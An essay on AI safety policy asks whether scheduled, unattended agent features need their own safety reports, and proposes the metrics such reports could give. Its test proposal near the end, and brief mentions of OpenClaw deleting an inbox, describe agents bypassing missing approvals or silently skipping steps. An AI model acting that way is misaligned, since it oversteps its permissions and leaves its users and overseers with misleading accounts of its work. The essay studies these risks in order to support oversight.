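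OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before employees use it for practical work, and again before its public release. At each stage, OpenAI considers what the model can access as well as what it can do. However, a public model has already passed the last stage, and OpenAI doesn't mention a further review when a product starts running it on a schedule.

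Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. A new product feature does not trigger a Risk Report or a separate analysis.

According to Anthropic's list of versions (2026), version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026, the day before Claude Cowork gained scheduled tasks. Version 3.4, apparently still the current one, took effect on 8 July, the day after Anthropic began moving those tasks to its own servers. The timing was a coincidence in both cases, and none of the revisions listed between the two versions concerns product features. The Chrome extension had gained scheduled tasks under an earlier version,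 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in which the company promised not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic uses the term catastrophic risks for dangers such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It says it deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects. Scheduled tasks could still enter a Risk Report indirectly, because Anthropic commits to either maintaining the safeguards it describes in a report or reporting noteworthy changes to them. If one report listed user approval as a safeguard and a new feature removed it, the next report should mention the change, though that report might not appear for six months.

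Google's policy also focuses on the model. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* addresses "severe risks" from the "high-impact capabilities" of frontier models. It was published on 17 April 2026, about a month before Google announced Gemini Spark. In the previous version, the company committed to assessing the risks of each new frontier model for its first external release. Its *Frontier safety* page adds that the company looks for dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life. Both commitments would apply to Gemini 3.5, the model behind Spark, but neither obviously applies to a decision to run that model while its user is offline.

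Other developers have similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The policies commonly set thresholds at which particular capabilities would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. A scheduler may make a model more useful without bringing it closer to such a threshold.

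### What the law adds

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, before Cowork gained scheduled tasks and Google released Spark. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The National Law Review explains that a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A scheduler sends text to the model but doesn't change the model itself, so adding one probably doesn't require a report. It is less clear whether a report is required if the developer also trains the model further for long unattended jobs.

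According to the law firm ZwillGen, the transparency report includes basic facts about the model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. A developer could mention unattended runs under intended uses, so readers would at least know that it had this use in mind when it released the model.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes everyday harm. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, gives the threshold as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition includes cases where a model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without "meaningful human oversight". An assistant that misfiles a school bulletin at night also acts without human oversight, but the definition doesn't cover it because the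 mistake isn't a crime. California's Department of Technology must review some of the law's definitions every year, so the law's scope could change.

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the July 2025 version, a developer that signs must update its report on a model if it has reason to think the report's case for the model's safety no longer holds. A material change in the model's tools, or in how other products use it, can be such a reason. This fits an always-on agent better than California's wording does. But the code is about "systemic risks", and the report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the public sees at most a summary.

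OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both as the framework that California requires and as a public summary of the company's safety framework under the EU code. When it announced the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Policy or law | What triggers a report or review | Does a scheduler alone count? | Harms covered |
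|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | A new model, a large gain in capability or a significant change in deployment | Possibly, if it makes earlier reports inapplicable | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | The passage of three to six months, or a much more capable or riskier model | No | Existential threats and others of similar severity |
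| Google DeepMind's framework | A new frontier model or a dangerous level of capability | Apparently not | Severe risks |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Probably not | In its risk definition, more than 50 people or $1 billion |
| EU code of practice | A new model, or a material change in its capabilities, tools or use | Possibly | Systemic risks |

A company could follow all five and still publish nothing about a task that archives the wrong messages every night.

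### Products that have their own card

OpenAI has sometimes published safety results for products that most users would have thought of as features of ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* promised to publish findings "with each frontier model release", as the company had done for GPT-4o, o1 and several other releases. Those included Operator, which used a web browser for people, and deep research, which wrote long reports.

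ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, is the best precedent for scheduled work, because users could set a completed job to repeat. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests in the agent's system card. OpenAI checked whether the agent followed its usage policies, how well it resisted attempts to bypass its restrictions, how often it invented facts and whether it treated people fairly. It also tested the agent's autonomy and its capabilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

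That description doesn't mention recurring runs, but the card may still discuss them, since the description also omits prompt injection and OpenAI refers users to the card for its defences against that. A developer could test each listed subject thoroughly without running the same job twice.

Some of ChatGPT agent's safeguards depended on the user being present. It asked for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout, and it had a "watch mode" in which the user oversaw critical actions live. Results from tests in which someone watches and responds don't apply to a scheduled job that runs unattended. The agent also worked in a virtual browser and a terminal with limited network access, and those restrictions hold whether or not anyone is present. A useful system card would therefore identify which safeguards need a person.

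Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found agent-specific system cards for only four: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In a case study in the same paper, they say only ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card, and they don't explain the difference. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information on outside testing for 23. Nine developers had reported their agents' results on capability tests.

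They also looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as its safeguards and known incidents, which makes 240 entries in all. They found no public information for 135 of these, or 56%. Claude Code was the only agent with information for all eight.

The index shows what companies publish more reliably than what they test. Staufer and colleagues used public information and didn't test the agents themselves, so a company with a blank entry may test carefully but keep the results private. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. The index also predates Spark, dots and Claude Duet.

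Event-triggered agents appeared in business software before they appeared in consumer assistants. Staufer and colleagues name six products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise, whose agents can start when an email arrives or a database changes and then work without human involvement. Business agents had the most missing safety information, at 66% of entries, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Many makers of business agents focus on data security certificates and leave customers to set up safeguards.

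HubSpot's Breeze, an agent builder for marketing and sales teams, requires approval for actions by default, but automatically triggered agents can run without approval. An outside firm tested Breeze for security weaknesses, but HubSpot hasn't published the methods or results.

### Whether a separate report would help

The usual argument against a report for every feature is that nobody would read them all. How true this is depends on what counts as a feature. The eight launches compared in the previous section were spread over about twenty months at four companies, so one report for each would have meant a new one every two or three months. Journalists and researchers could easily read that many. But if every new trigger, connected app and permission setting needed a report, there would be dozens a year, and the important ones would be hard to find.

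A better objection is that a separate report would repeat work. If two features use the same model, testing its knowledge of chemical weapons twice wastes effort. OpenAI similarly expects in its Preparedness Framework that "many safeguards can be reused across different deployments". A report on a scheduler could refer readers to the model's card for such subjects, as long as it named the right card.

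A report can also go out of date. Within a few months in 2026, Anthropic changed which actions Claude Code's cloud tasks could take without asking and which branches they could publish to. A report written in April would have been misleading by autumn. Developers would need to date each report and revise it whenever they loosened a permission. That is more work than publishing once, but about as much as keeping a help page accurate.

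A more basic problem is that the company would be reporting on itself. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, considers Anthropic's Risk Reports valuable but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google's framework for limited outside accountability. A developer could choose easy tests and publish a reassuring report. Staufer and colleagues see a mild form of "safety-washing" in developers that publish general principles but few results. The contents of a report therefore matter more than the number of reports.

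The main argument for a report is that, without one, outsiders can't tell whether the developer tested the feature with nobody present. The model card may not show this. Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the instructions and limits around it, its tools, and the environment where it runs. It warns that a well-trained model can still fail if one of the other parts is badly set up. A scheduler changes the software around the model and may also change the environment, for instance by moving the work from a laptop to a server.

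The case of OpenAI's long-running model supports this. OpenAI's existing deployment tests were intended for models that worked for shorter periods, and they missed the unwanted behaviour. The case shows that a company with extensive testing can miss faults that appear only under the conditions of real use. It doesn't show that longer runs alone caused the problem, because the model was also new.

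OpenAI also cautions that test conditions will never match real ones exactly. Even a good report would therefore leave some risks undiscovered, but it would show readers which conditions the developer had tested.

A reasonable compromise would be to require a safety report only when a feature can change something without approval or when a stranger can start a run. This rule would exempt the reminders that ChatGPT Tasks sent in January 2025 but cover event-triggered tasks, because a stranger's email may start one. It would also exempt Pulse, even though Pulse read people's mailboxes every night, so a separate paragraph on private data might be appropriate for such features.

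### What a short report could contain

Two or three pages could cover most of what a user or an outside researcher needs to know. The report should begin with the actions the assistant may take, listed separately for each way a run can start. The table lists them for an invented email assistant.

| How the run starts | Read mail | Archive mail | Send mail | Spend money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks | Yes | Yes | After approval | After approval |
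| A timer | Yes | Up to 100 messages a day | Drafts only | No |
| An incoming email | That email only | No | Drafts only | No |
| The assistant's own choice | Yes | No | No | No |

The report should also explain whether software enforces each limit or the model is only told to follow it. Knowing this beforehand could have helped the person whose inbox OpenClaw began deleting.

The same average error rate can result from very different problems. Suppose a developer tests 100 daily tasks for 30 days and finds harmful errors in 150 of the 3,000 runs, a rate of 5%. Five tasks might have badly worded instructions and fail every day while the other 95 never fail, in which case the developer should help people write and check their instructions. Or every run might have an independent 5% chance of failing, in which case about 79 of the 100 tasks would fail at least once during the month and the developer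 would need a more reliable model. The safety report should therefore give the share of tasks that failed at least once as well as the share of runs that failed.

To measure missed alerts, the developer has to know what the assistant should have found. It could set up test mailboxes, plant messages that call for an alert, and count how many the assistant reports. If the assistant misses none of 300 independent planted messages, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate for messages of that kind is below 1%. With real events, a task that encounters two relevant ones a month would need twelve and a half years to reach 300. The report should also give the false-alarm rate, since an assistant that sends an alert on every run would never miss anything.

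The developer should report how long mistakes go unnoticed, including the slowest cases. Suppose people notice half of all mistakes within four hours, but a tenth take three weeks or more. An hourly task could repeat a typical mistake about four times, and one of the slowest tenth at least 504 times.

Complaints leave out mistakes that nobody has noticed. A better method would be to recruit volunteers who agree to let the developer plant harmless errors in their scheduled tasks over a month, then count how many errors the volunteers find and how long they take to find them. Ordinary users would probably do somewhat worse, because the volunteers would know to expect errors.

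**Behaviour without approval.** Here the developer would give the assistant jobs that need consent and leave every request unanswered for, say, twelve hours. The report would show how often the assistant:

- waited,
- stopped and explained why,
- finished the rest of the job without mentioning the missing step, or
- found another way to do what it hadn't received permission to do.

The last result is the most serious. The tests should include complex tasks, because Anthropic reports that Claude checks in with its user about twice as often on these as on simple ones. A test of simple tasks would include too few situations where Claude would normally check in.

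The number of incidents in real use is hard to interpret without the number of runs. Forty incidents would be alarming in 10,000 runs but reassuring in 100 million, if the developer was looking for them. The report should give separate incident rates for attended and unattended runs and explain how each incident was discovered. Comparing the two rates would still be imperfect, because people may schedule their easier jobs and stay present for the harder ones.

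OpenAI may already have some of this information, since it now monitors its frontier models in most of the settings where people use them. Most of the other tests need only test accounts and a few weeks.

Comparing companies would be harder. Anthropic points out that there is no rigorous standard way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection or how reliably they signal uncertainty. Each company uses its own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results. Anthropic suggests that standards bodies such as NIST, the US government's standards agency, could maintain shared tests. Until they do, a developer could publish its test tasks with its results so that outside researchers could repeat the tests on its product and a competitor's.
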